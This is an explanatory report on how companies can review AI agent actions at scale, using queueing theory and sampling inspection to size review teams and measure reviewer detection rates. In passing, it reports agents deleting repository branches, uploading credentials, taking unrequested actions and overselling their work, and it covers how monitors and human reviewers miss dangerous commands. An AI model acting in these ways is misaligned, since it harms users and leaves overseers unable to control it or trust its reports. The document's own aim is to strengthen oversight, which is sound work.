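# Human approval of AI agent actions at scale: queueing models and sampling inspection

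## Why people cannot approve every agent action

An AI agent is an AI system that can use tools to act outside itself, such as by running code, moving files, sending messages or paying a bill. Developers, companies and policymakers commonly ask that a person approve an agent's actions, or at least the risky ones. This works when one agent proposes a few steps an hour, but not when agents take many thousands of steps a day, because a person needs longer to judge a step than an agent needs to propose the next one. Whoever runs the agents must then choose which actions a person reviews beforehand and find another way to learn about harm among the rest. Two branches of applied mathematics that developed in the telephone industry help with these tasks, queueing theory with the first and acceptance sampling with the second.

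### Agents, sandboxes and approval prompts

When a chatbot writes a bad command, a person still has to run it, but an agent can run the command itself. An agent action is any step by which an agent affects something outside itself, such as a shell command (a typed instruction to a computer's operating system), a payment or an email.

Harmful actions often look like ordinary work. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents from the internal log of Anthropic, which develops the coding agent Claude Code. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (parallel versions of a program's code) from a shared repository. In others, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster or tried to change the structure of a live database. Anthropic attributed these incidents to overeagerness, meaning that the model went further than the user had intended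 while trying to finish its task.

Software makers limit such damage first with a sandbox, a closed-off part of a computer where an agent's commands can run without reaching anything outside it. The default sandbox of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, lets the agent read files, edit inside one designated folder and run local commands there. Everything else, including most network use, needs permission. To request it, the agent's software shows the user an approval prompt, a message that displays the proposed action and asks the user to approve or refuse it. An action waiting for a person's decision is called a held action. Some products now send the action to an automated reviewer instead, a separate model or classifier that allows it, blocks it or passes it to a person.

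### The arithmetic of volume

OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) shows how these layers reduce the number of actions that reach a person. Of 10,000 Codex actions inside the company, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and ran without review. The other 720 went to an automated reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer route and continued. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user.

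If a person needs two minutes to judge one action, the total time needed for human review depends almost entirely on where in this sequence the review happens.

| What a person reviews | Actions | Time at 2 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Every action | 10,000 | 333 hours |
| Actions that leave the sandbox | 720 | 24 hours |
| Actions on which the agent stops after a denial | 3 | 6 minutes |

The first row is about two months of full-time work for one person. OpenAI calls the snapshot illustrative, and the ratios change with the task and with how restrictive the sandbox is. The seven denials are one model's decisions on 720 requests, not a count of harmful actions. Nobody in this arrangement looked at the 9,280 actions inside the sandbox, and Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that a model could also misbehave there.

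Before OpenAI introduced the automated reviewer, users faced roughly what the middle row shows, and they found ways around it. Some turned the sandbox off. A sizable minority at OpenAI had a standing rule that approved any command beginning with "python", which allows nearly anything a programmer could want to do, including harmful actions. Others approved commands they did not understand. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users accept 93% of the prompts they see and stop paying close attention as the number of prompts grows. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two imaginary safeguards, one that sends a reviewer five actions a day and one that sends five hundred, and argues that the reviewer is likely to approve a malicious action by reflex if it comes late in the longer stream.

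Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from customers' traffic in late 2025 and early 2026. A tool call is one use of one tool, a slightly broader category than an agent action because some calls only read a file. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval requirement. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

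Anthropic treats its figures for human involvement, including the 73%, as upper bounds, because Claude did the classifying and a staff check found that it sometimes reported a human where there was none. The 73% counts any call with a human "in some way" in the loop, which is a much weaker condition than a human approving each action. Involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. One explanation Anthropic offers is that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. The sample also covers only one provider and gives extra weight to jobs with many steps, and real actions in it cannot be told apart from simulated ones.

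Experience also changes how people supervise agents. New users of Claude Code use full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by their 750th session they use it in more than 40%. Over a similar span, the share of turns they interrupt rises from 5% to around 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions to watching and stepping in. It advises regulators against requiring human approval of every action, arguing that this would add friction without necessarily adding safety. Anthropic sells Claude Code and gains from fewer interruptions, so its interpretation deserves some caution. Even if that interpretation is wrong, a fleet of agents can produce more work without there being any more people to check it, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out.

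### The two jobs of human review

Human review of agent actions serves different purposes before and after execution. Approval before execution can prevent harm. For example, a reviewer who sees that a payment is wrong can stop it before it goes out. Inspection after execution is too late to prevent the harm, but it measures how much harm is getting through and triggers a response when the amount is too high. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy agents, sorts safeguards into prevention, recovery and assurance. Approval is a form of prevention. Inspection fits best under assurance, and its findings trigger recovery, in which someone stops the agent, revokes its access or rolls back what it did.

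Neither job can replace the other. Held actions are a poor guide to the overall level of harm because they were chosen for looking risky. A reviewer who finds that 2% of them are harmful still doesn't know what share of the actions that ran without approval were harmful. A random sample of those actions provides an estimate, and it includes actions that never trigger a prompt, both those inside the sandbox and those an automated reviewer allowed. The harmful-action rate, written p, is the share of actions in a stated stream that meet a written definition of harm. The undetected harmful-action rate is the number of harmful actions that ran and that nobody caught, divided by the number of all actions.

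The same people usually decide on held actions and check sampled ones. In a model of office work, *Queue & AI* (2026) treats each minute spent checking one AI output as a minute of delay for everything waiting behind it, and the same applies here. Held actions are more urgent because an agent may be idle until someone decides on them. Sampled actions have already run, so checking them can wait a few hours unless the agent is repeating a mistake.

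A person in the right place may still fail to notice the harm. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the presence of an overseer does not make oversight reliable, and that long use of automation wears down the skills an overseer needs. According to *Approval is not oversight* (Unless, 2026), Anthropic found that human review caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Any calculation that assumes perfect reviewers will therefore be too optimistic, perhaps by a wide margin.

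### Queueing theory

Queueing theory is the mathematical study of waiting lines. It predicts how long work will wait, based on how often it arrives, how long each piece takes and how many people are there to do it. The theory began with telephones. MacTutor's *Agner Krarup Erlang* recounts that Erlang, a Danish mathematician, joined the Copenhagen Telephone Company in 1908 and showed the following year that calls made at random follow the Poisson distribution, a formula for how many independent events occur in a given period. In 1917 he published formulas for a telephone exchange whose lines are all busy. INFORMS's *Queueing Models*, a history from the professional society for operations research, describes the two still in use: one for callers who give up at once, and one, now called Erlang C, for callers who wait until a line is free. Companies later used his formulas to decide how many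 people to employ in call centres. An agent whose action is held for approval is like a caller who waits, and the reviewers are like the telephone lines.

The quantities carry over directly. The arrival rate λ is the number of reviews requested per hour, the service rate μ is the number one reviewer finishes per hour, and m is the number of reviewers. Utilisation ρ is the share of the team's capacity in use:

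ρ = λ / (mμ)

While ρ is above 1, work arrives faster than the team can finish it and the backlog grows. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* therefore recommends that organisations set a maximum sustainable load per reviewer and, when the load exceeds it, slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

### Acceptance sampling

Acceptance sampling is a way of deciding whether to accept a large batch of items, called a lot, by inspecting a random sample. An inspector examines n items and accepts the lot if at most c of them are defective, and the pair (n, c) is the sampling plan. Harold Dodge, an engineer at Western Electric and then Bell Telephone Laboratories, developed the method with Harry Romig in the 1920s for telephone equipment that the Bell System made in quantities too large to check piece by piece. Their first joint paper, *A Method of Sampling Inspection*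 (1929), presented the method as a way to protect the consumer from defective material at the least inspection expense. The method spread during the Second World War, when the American military applied it to bullets. NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?* points out that testing every bullet would leave none to ship.

A sampling plan can lead to two kinds of error. The producer's risk α is the probability of rejecting a good lot, and the consumer's risk β is the probability of accepting a bad one. The planner defines "good" by an acceptable rate p1, at which the plan should nearly always accept the lot, and "bad" by a limit rate p2, at which it should nearly always reject it. The textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives 5% for α and 10% for β as the customary values.

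A lot might be ten days of one agent's actions. Rejecting the lot means halting or at least restricting the agent while people review what it did. The producer's risk is then the chance of halting a good agent and losing its work. The consumer's risk is the chance of clearing a bad agent, which then continues to do harm.

*Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (Dodge and Romig, 1941) illustrates the two risks with a lot of 1,000 pieces, a limit rate of 3% defective, and normal production at 0.45% defective. An inspector checks 170 pieces and accepts the lot if no more than two are defective. A lot at the limit rate passes one time in ten, and normal production fails about one time in 24. If the pieces were agent actions, a batch of 1,000 with 30 harmful actions would pass one time in ten. Few organisations would tolerate a limit near 3%, and lower limits need larger samples.

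Two of Dodge and Romig's assumptions do not hold for agent actions. They assumed that inspection never overlooks a defect, but people reading agent logs do miss defects. They also assumed that inspectors replace every defective piece they find, but some agent actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone. Dodge and Romig also warned that sampling may be the wrong tool for characteristics of vital importance when full inspection is feasible. That is a reason to hold the most dangerous actions for approval and sample only from the rest.

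### An invented company

The calculations use an invented company whose agents take 100,000 actions in an eight-hour working day, or about three and a half every second. Of these actions, 0.1% are harmful, or 100 a day. The company employs five reviewers, who take an average of two minutes per review and work at 80% utilisation. The other 20% of their time is left free because requests arrive unevenly. All of these figures are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

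| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Agent actions per day | 100,000 |
| Harmful-action rate p | 0.1% (100 a day) |
| Reviewers m | 5 |
| Service rate μ | 30 reviews per hour each |
| Utilisation ρ | 80% |
| Reviews completed per day | 960 |
| of which held actions | 600 |
| of which a random sample of the rest | 360 |

Five people working without a pause could finish 1,200 reviews in eight hours. At 80% of that rate, they would review 960 actions, slightly under 1% of what the agents do. Approving every action at the same rate would take 521 reviewers.

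At either of two published rates, the company would have more actions to hold than the 600 a day its reviewers can handle. If its agents left their sandbox as often as OpenAI's did, 7,200 actions a day would cross the boundary, twelve times the limit. If 0.8% of its actions were irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, there would be 800 irreversible actions a day.

The sample is also small. In the worst case, all 100 harmful actions are among the 99,400 that ran without approval. A random sample of 360 of these would contain 0.36 harmful actions on average, and none on about 70% of days. Finding no harmful actions in one day's sample is therefore very weak evidence that the agents did no harm, and the company has to pool samples from many days to learn much.

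## Defining a harmful action and setting the rate to be held

The invented company's harmful-action rate of 0.1% has no meaning until someone writes down which actions count as harmful. Changing the definition can change the measured rate even if the agents behave exactly as before. In a footnote, Trębacz and colleagues report that their automated reviewer stopped 99.3% of synthetic prompt-injection attacks, in which hidden text is used to try to take control of an agent, when they counted three kinds of harm: running an attacker's code, stealing secrets and uploading data to an outside site. When they also counted destructive deletions and data tampering, the figure fell to 90.2%. The reviewer had let most of the missed cases through as not serious enough, and the researchers often agreed with it.

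### Writing the definition

Many definitions begin as a list. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation lists sending private data to untrusted destinations, probing for credentials, weakening security in a broad or persistent way, and taking destructive actions with a significant risk of irreversible damage. Organisations can edit the policy. A short list still leaves each reviewer to decide what "significant" means and what to do when the user wants the data destroyed.

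Anthropic handles both problems with two scales from 0 to 10. For *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a model graded coding sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged. The first scale measures severity. A fully reversible action inside the user's own workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file, scores 0. Deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. The second scale measures how explicitly the user asked for the action.

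Anthropic then counted sessions with an action that scored 7 or more for severity and that the user had not explicitly requested. Such actions appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions where people approved actions by hand, and in 2.4% of flagged sessions where an automated reviewer decided. Both rates apply only to sessions that the safety systems had already flagged as suspicious, not to ordinary use. The article also gives no reference points for the second scale, so anyone who uses it has to write their own. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a similar pairing of risk and user authorisation, in which the automated reviewer can approve a high-risk action if the user has authorised it clearly enough.

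Users may accept actions they did not ask for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant that took seven actions beyond its assigned task. Of the 34 participants who had to decide on every action, 30 approved an unrequested phone call to the airport, but only 7 approved a public post announcing that the user was travelling. Yan judges authorisation by the assigned task and records personal preference separately. A company would do well to do the same, because if "harmful" meant "anything the reviewer would refuse", the rate would depend on which reviewer was on duty.

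One of the fullest published definitions is in Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*. It covers overselling, where an agent's message would lead a reasonable user to believe that the work is more complete or better tested than the evidence shows. The procedure is to collect the agent's claims, look for the evidence behind each one, test the claim against it, and then screen out things that don't count, such as honest estimates. The definition also comes with worked examples. In a borderline one, an agent listed a menu link as "verified working" although it could not see the page. Transluce counts this as overselling, but not as severe, and marks it as a tough call. Transluce tried the definition on 100 random sessions and rewrote it where the results looked wrong. It was written for a language model to apply, but human reviewers also need a clear definition, a procedure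 and worked examples.

### How far reviewers agree

Simple percentage agreement is a misleading measure when harm is rare. Suppose that two reviewers each call 1% of actions harmful and pick them at random. They will agree on 98% of actions, nearly all of them harmless, without having any common idea of harm. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the share of cases on which the reviewers agree, and P_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each reviewer uses each label. κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. If the two reviewers each flagged ten of 1,000 actions and had five of those in common, they would agree on 99% of actions instead of 98%, and κ would be about 0.5. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more reviewers.

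For *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Emre Turan labelled 125 agent actions by hand as safe, needing approval or needing to be blocked. A language model then labelled the same actions while playing three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Fleiss' kappa across the three was 0.52. The cautious and strict reviewers agreed fairly well (0.71), but the pragmatic one agreed much less with either (0.42 and 0.47). The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45, so a company that replaced the pragmatic reviewer with the cautious one would see the share of actions judged not safe rise from 30% to 64%.

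These figures probably overstate the disagreement over ordinary work, because Turan chose hard cases, such as disguised deletion commands and harmless commands that look alarming. They also do not show how much human reviewers would disagree, because a model simulated every reviewer.

Yan's human annotators agreed much more closely. Three of them independently labelled 120 tools by what each tool can do, such as delete, send or spend. Their agreement was 0.88 on Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance. Fleiss' kappa was 0.89 on whether a tool handles sensitive data and whether it affects anything outside the user's own environment. This set also included ambiguous and high-stakes items. The comparison is imperfect because Yan used people and Turan used a model, but the annotators also had an easier kind of question. They were judging what is largely a matter of fact, such as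 whether a tool can delete files, whereas a judgement that a deletion is too risky depends on how much risk the reviewer will tolerate.

Other studies fit this explanation. *LPS-Bench* (2026) gave annotators a safety criterion written for each case, and two of them agreed on 210 of 216 agent runs (97%). In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), annotators judged more generally whether an agent had respected its authority and safety boundaries, and pairs agreed on 128 of 160 runs (80%). *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) kept a full set of written rules on screen while people judged single actions as safe or unsafe, and found 88.9% agreement, with an alpha of 0.76. Training may help too. In *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (2025), trained experts who flagged individual harmful steps reached a kappa of 0.82.

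A definition should therefore ask reviewers for facts as far as possible, and a written rule should determine the verdict from those facts. Reviewers might record whether the action deleted anything, whether someone can restore it, who received the data, and whether the user had asked for it to go there. Shang and colleagues list six factors that could be turned into such questions: how harmful the action's direct result is, how many people or things it touches, how vulnerable they are, how much else depends on them, whether anyone can step in before it takes effect, and whether anyone can undo it. The rule still contains a judgement about acceptable risk, but the company makes that judgement once, instead of each reviewer making it every two minutes.

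Some cases will remain in dispute. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), two experts labelled each output independently and flagged the ones they were unsure about, and a third expert settled the disputes. The researchers correctly calculated agreement from the original labels, since the settled ones would hide the disagreement. A company can add each settled case to its definition as a worked example.

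Shang and colleagues dropped eight of their 251 test items, mostly because the request was unclear or more than one label was defensible. A company would bias its rate by dropping such cases from a sample of real actions, but it can report the rate with and without the disputed cases counted as harmful. If a sample of 3,600 contains four clearly harmful actions and three disputed ones, the rate is 0.11% without the disputed cases and 0.19% with them.

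### Severity classes

Under a single limit on all harm, an overwritten file counts the same as a leaked codebase. An agent fleet could meet a limit of 0.1% whether its 100 mistakes a day were trivial or disastrous. Turan's cost table weights letting through an action that should have been blocked 50 times as heavily as needlessly interrupting a person, and letting through one that only needed approval 5 times as heavily. Turan chose these weights rather than measuring them, and a company would have to choose its own.

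Separate classes also keep rare events visible. SecurityBrief New Zealand, a trade publication, reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of its internal coding sessions over five months. About 1,000 triggered moderate-severity alerts, many from deliberate tests, and no real session triggered an alert at the highest level. A combined total would have hidden the absence of highest-level alerts from real sessions, which is probably the result the company cares about most.

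Three classes of harm are enough for the hypothetical company. Minor harm is easy to fix, serious harm takes substantial work to repair, and critical harm is harm the company could not accept even once. Nearly all of its 100 harmful actions a day are minor.

### The unit and the lot

A rate also needs a unit. Trębacz and colleagues count actions, while Transluce counts sessions and finds severe overselling in 1.8% of them, so their rates are not comparable. If 0.1% of actions are harmful, harmful actions occur independently, and each session has 100 actions, about 9.5% of sessions will contain at least one harmful action. In practice, harmful actions often cluster, which lowers the share of sessions affected.

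Counting actions matches the way approval works, and one action takes much less time to check than a whole session. But harmless-looking steps can add up to harm. Turan's example is an agent that reads a secret, writes it to a public file and then publishes the file. Overselling raises the same problem, because a reviewer can only recognise a false claim by comparing it with what the agent did earlier. A task, meaning everything the agent does to fulfil one request, is the natural unit for judging whether the user authorised something, but it may run across several sessions.

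The hypothetical company counts individual actions and shows reviewers the user's request and the steps that led to each action. To detect harm that builds up over many steps, it would also need a separate, smaller sample of whole sessions.

The next choice is which actions to group into one lot. The US Atomic Energy Commission's *Acceptance Sampling Plans* (1973) requires each lot to contain items of a single type, made under essentially the same conditions and at essentially the same time. For agents, this means the same model version, the same permissions and the same kind of work. A model update should start a new lot, since a good record under the old model is weak evidence about the new one.

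Small lots are more uniform, but reviewers can check fewer actions in each. Suppose the company runs 100 similar agents and gives each one its own ten-day lot. Its 3,600 sampled actions would be divided into 36 per agent. If an agent did harm at ten times the normal rate, its sample would still contain no harmful actions about 70% of the time. Pooling the agents into one ten-day lot of a million actions works better, as long as they are alike. However, pooling can mask one bad agent in a good average, and rejecting the lot means halting all of the agents.

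### Choosing the acceptable rate and the limit rate

Setting an acceptable rate of harmful actions means accepting some, though nobody wants any. The US Atomic Energy Commission describes the acceptable rate of defects as a compromise between a purchaser who wants perfection but can't afford it and a supplier whose people and machines can't deliver it. It says the choice comes down to weighing the cost of inspection against the cost of the defects that get through.

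A simple calculation gives a starting point. Let H be the cost of halting the agents and reviewing their work, L the average cost of one harmful action, and N the number of actions in the next lot. If the agents carry on at a harmful-action rate p, the expected damage is N × p × L. Halting them pays for itself, provided it cures the problem, once p is above

p* = H / (N × L)

The table assumes that a halt costs $150,000 and that a lot has a million actions. The costs per action are also invented.

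| Class | Example | Cost per harmful action | Break-even rate p* | Harmful actions per lot at p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Overwriting a file that has a backup | $50 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| Serious | Deleting rows from a live database | $500 | 0.03% | 300 |
| Critical | Leaking all the source code | $5 million | 0.000003% | 0.03 |

The acceptable rate p1 should be below the break-even rate, and the limit rate p2 should be above it. For minor harm, the company could set p1 at 0.1%, roughly its present level, and p2 at 0.5%. For serious harm, it could set each at a tenth of these values. It should not choose a p1 that its agents rarely achieve, because the plan would keep halting agents that are working normally. It also cannot set p1 and p2 too close together, because telling two similar rates apart takes a large sample and the company can check only 3,600 actions per lot.

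### Limiting a rate and limiting a count

For critical harm, the break-even point is 0.03 actions per lot. Sampling is badly suited to that level because the company is trying to keep a count at zero rather than limit a rate.

A limit on the rate of harmful actions allows more of them as the agents do more work. If the company's traffic doubles to 200,000 actions a day, a rate of 0.1% means 200 harmful actions a day instead of 100. Under a sampling plan, the two situations would count as equally good. The size of the lot barely affects how well a sample measures a rate. In an example from the US Atomic Energy Commission, an inspector checks 20 items from a lot in which 5% are defective. The chance of finding no defects is 35.5% if the lot has 1,000 items and 35.8% if it is infinitely large.

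Finding a fixed number of harmful actions is another matter. Suppose that D of the N actions in a lot are harmful, and a reviewer who never makes mistakes checks n of them at random. Each harmful action has a chance of 1 − n/N of escaping the sample, so the chance that all of them escape is approximately

(1 − n/N)^D

For a 95% chance of including at least one, this probability must equal 0.05. The table gives the result for a lot of 100,000 actions, one day's work at the invented company.

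| Harmful actions in the lot | Sample needed | Review time at 2 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 300 | 10 hours |
| 100 | about 2,950 | 98 hours |
| 10 | about 25,900 | 863 hours |
| 1 | 95,000 | 3,167 hours |

If the lot contains 100 harmful actions, checking 3% of it gives a 95% chance of including at least one. If it contains only one, the chance of including it equals the share of the lot that the reviewer checks, so a 95% chance requires checking 95% of the lot. Reviewers also make mistakes. The US Atomic Energy Commission cites studies in which people who inspected every item under the best conditions were 85% to 95% effective at separating good products from bad. At the lower end of that range, checking all 100,000 actions would not give a 95% chance of finding the harmful one. The source code would also already be public by the time a reviewer found it.

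A harm that must never happen therefore needs approval beforehand or a technical block. A block is safer wherever the agent can do its work without the action. In Yan's study, 35 participants wrote standing rules for their assistant, and 23 of them chose "ask me" for access to private information. The assistant then asked those 23 to let it read their bank transactions and private messages, which the task did not require, and they approved 32 of the 46 requests. A "never" rule would have stopped all 46 without blocking anything the task needed. The participants knew the data was not real, so they may have been less careful than usual.

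Claude Code has a category of "hard denies", which includes sending code or secrets to an outside destination. Its automated reviewer is designed never to approve these actions, and a user who wants one has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. But the reviewer is a classifier, so it can block only the actions it correctly identifies. A firmer block is to withhold the access an action needs, for instance by giving the agent no password for the live database and no network route out of the company.

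## Measuring how many harmful actions reviewers catch

The detection probability, d, is the chance that a reviewer recognises a harmful action when shown one. The false-alarm probability, e, is the chance that a reviewer calls a harmless action harmful when shown one. In recent experiments with AI agents, the average d ranged from about 14% to 76%. A company that borrowed one of these figures could be wrong by a factor of five, so it has to measure d for its own reviewers.

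### What an approval rate can show

The easiest figure to collect is the share of actions that reviewers approve. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and suggests that many of them are clicking by reflex. They may well be, but the approval rate alone does not show it. If p is the harmful-action rate among the prompts, the share approved is

p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − e)

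Suppose that 3% of prompts are harmful. A perfect reviewer refuses only the harmful prompts and approves the other 97%. A reviewer who reads nothing and refuses 3% of prompts at random also approves 97%, including about 97% of the harmful ones. If only 0.1% of prompts are harmful, the approval rate barely depends on d, the share of harmful prompts that reviewers refuse. An approval rate of 97% then implies that e, the share of harmless prompts they refuse, is 3.0% if they catch no harmful prompts and 2.9% if they catch them all.

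Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes and 3% of permission prompts. Users are clearly willing to refuse Claude. The gap between the two rates doesn't measure carelessness either, because a plan gives users much more to disagree with than a routine command does.

A rising approval rate is just as hard to interpret. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests (proposed changes to a shared program) from coding agents. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, their approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and they left 22% fewer comments on the code. Approval of human-written changes in the same repositories fell over roughly the same months. Yu and colleagues think the reviewers were probably getting used to approving. However, they did not measure code quality, and the agents were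 updated during the study, so the code may have improved, which could also explain the additional approvals and fewer comments.

### Building test actions

A seeded test action is a harmful action, made safe to approve, that a company places among real ones. Because the company knows the right answer, the share of tests that reviewers catch directly estimates d. Many airports do the same with threat image projection. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who score below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

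To build a test, staff can take a real action from the logs and change it until it meets the written definition of harm, for example by altering the destination of an upload. The test also needs the user's request and the earlier steps, since reviewers see these for real actions. A test set made from past incidents that reviewers caught would overstate d, because those incidents are already known to be catchable. Staff should add incidents that were discovered in other ways, such as through a customer's complaint, and write some cases from scratch.

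In its experiment with paid testers, Anthropic made the tests safe by changing only the text on the screen, so approving a dangerous command never ran it. A company can add a test to the queue as an extra item, with no agent waiting for the answer and an approve button that only records it. A test in the random sample is a fake log entry, and any passwords and addresses in it should also be fake. If the reviewer refuses the action, the screen should immediately show that it was a test, before anyone halts an agent or calls the security team. The company must remove tests from its data before it calculates a harmful-action rate.

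Reviewers must not be able to tell tests from real actions. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 professional screeners rated 600 test images from their own airport, in which software had inserted a threat. They judged that 34% of the images contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scene, such as a weapon lying where nobody would hide it. The share was 65% when the threat was among loose items in a tray and 8% when it was in a bag. Screeners at this airport caught 88% of test images, but they may have caught some of them by spotting the flaws.

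An equivalent flaw in an agent test would be a file path that does not exist in the project, or a request unlike the user's usual ones. Before using a batch of tests, a company can mix them with real actions and ask a few colleagues to pick out the fakes. It should also retire a test once a reviewer has seen it.

### Measuring false alarms and review time

A company can estimate e from real actions, because nearly all of them are harmless. A second reviewer checks the actions that the first one refused, and e is the number of mistaken refusals divided by the number of harmless actions reviewed. Even a small e creates a lot of work. Suppose the invented company checks 3,600 sampled actions, of which 0.1% are harmful, with a d of 50% and an e of 5%. Its reviewers will raise about two correct alarms and 180 false ones, and someone has to recheck them all.

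Review time should be measured from when the reviewer opens the action to when they decide, excluding time in the queue. In Yu and colleagues' data, the median time from a pull request's submission to its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but the researchers doubt that people spent longer reading. Most of the increase was probably waiting time. For staffing, the company needs the mean review time, because the service rate μ, in reviews per hour, is 60 divided by the mean review time in minutes. The median is usually lower because the few very long reviews barely affect it.

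### How many tests are needed

The number of tests depends on how precise the estimate has to be. For a margin of error M at 95% confidence, the company needs about

n = 1.96² × d(1 − d) / M²

Near a d of one half, a margin of 5 percentage points takes 385 tests.

| True value of d | Tests for ±5 points | Tests for ±10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 385 | 97 |
| 25% or 75% | 289 | 73 |
| 10% or 90% | 139 | 35 |

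The company does not know d in advance, so it should plan for 385 tests. At two minutes each, they take about 13 hours of review time. If one in every 100 of the company's 960 daily reviews is a test, all 385 take 40 working days.

The 385 tests give one figure for the whole team and all kinds of harm combined. Split among five reviewers, they come to 77 each, with a margin of error of about 11 points per person. With only 20 tests in a month, a reviewer whose true d is 50% could easily score anywhere from 30% to 70%. An airport-style rule that sent people for retraining after one bad month would then mostly retrain people who had been unlucky. Separate figures for minor, serious and critical harm also need separate sets of tests.

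### Reviewers who are not expecting harm

Anthropic's finding that human review caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands comes from a test of this kind. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and 143 testers refused it. The margin of error on the 13.6% figure is about 2 points. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

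Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue or habit is the obvious explanation, but part of the drop could come from a difference between fast and slow testers. People who click quickly get through more prompts, and Anthropic does not say whether it chose the position of the dangerous command at random.

The setting was also artificial. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose, so some may have noticed the danger and approved anyway. Anthropic describes them as professional testers in one place and as paid developers in another, so it is unclear how much they knew about shell commands. It does not report how often they refused harmless commands. The company published the result while announcing that automated review would become the default in Claude Code, so it had a commercial interest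 in human reviewers scoring poorly. The study is good evidence that people approve dangerous commands when their attention is on other work, but weaker evidence about trained staff whose job is to review.

### Reviewers who know to look for it

People do much better when finding harm is the task. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* analyses a browser game in which players approve or refuse a coding agent's commands under time pressure. Across 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions, the average player missed about a third of the threats. Players knew that some commands were malicious, and about 34% of all commands were.

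Players caught some kinds of threat much more often than others. They missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on the computer, but 35% of commands that reached outside the task, for example to read a file of cloud passwords. They most often missed "npm run analyze", which runs a script stored in the project, failing to catch it 64.7% of the time. The agent's history, just above the prompt, showed that the script sent data to an outside address. Players missed the three commands of this type 52.5% of the time.

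The overall value of d therefore depends on the mix of tests. If half of a company's tests were obviously destructive commands and half were commands hidden in scripts, reviewers with the players' abilities would catch 68% of the tests. If 90% of the real harmful actions were hidden in scripts, the same reviewers would catch only 52% of those actions. Reporting d separately for each kind of harm avoids this problem.

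Players also refused many harmless commands. They blocked the deletion of a folder of build output 45% of the time, and a switch to the company's internal package registry 59% of the time. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking at most a fifth of the safe commands. The game's author warns that threats are far rarer in real work and that the time pressure was artificial. Some players may not have been trying, since 7% approved every prompt.

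In Yan's study, the 34 participants who decided on every action approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions (40%), so d was about 60%. They may have noticed more than that, because a person can see that nobody asked for travel insurance and still decide to buy it. They refused about 6% of the actions that the task required, and spent an average of eight seconds on each decision. Another group decided on only ten actions instead of 18, because a model had already approved the other eight. They were no more careful, and approved 46% of the overreaching actions. Sessions lasted only about 11 minutes on average, so the study provides little evidence about fatigue.

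### Harm that takes work to find

Reviewers can catch some harm only by checking what the agent has produced. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), 36 people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the automatic checks but violated a requirement. Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%), ranging from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

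Dissanayake and colleagues also traced where the checking failed. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the automatic checks. In 40 they examined something relevant to the task's requirements, and in 35 they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect. In five of those 35, they did not recognize what the evidence meant. A log showing that a reviewer opened the file and ran a test is therefore weak evidence that the reviewer would have found the problem.

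Confidence was no better a guide, since participants who missed a defect rated theirs at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. Neither eye movements, recorded with smart glasses, nor heart activity, recorded with a watch, reliably separated the defects people fixed from the ones they missed. Time was more informative. Tasks with a fixed defect took 10.8 minutes on average, compared with 5.8 for the others. But some of the extra time may have gone into making the repair, so none of these measures is an obvious substitute for seeded tests.

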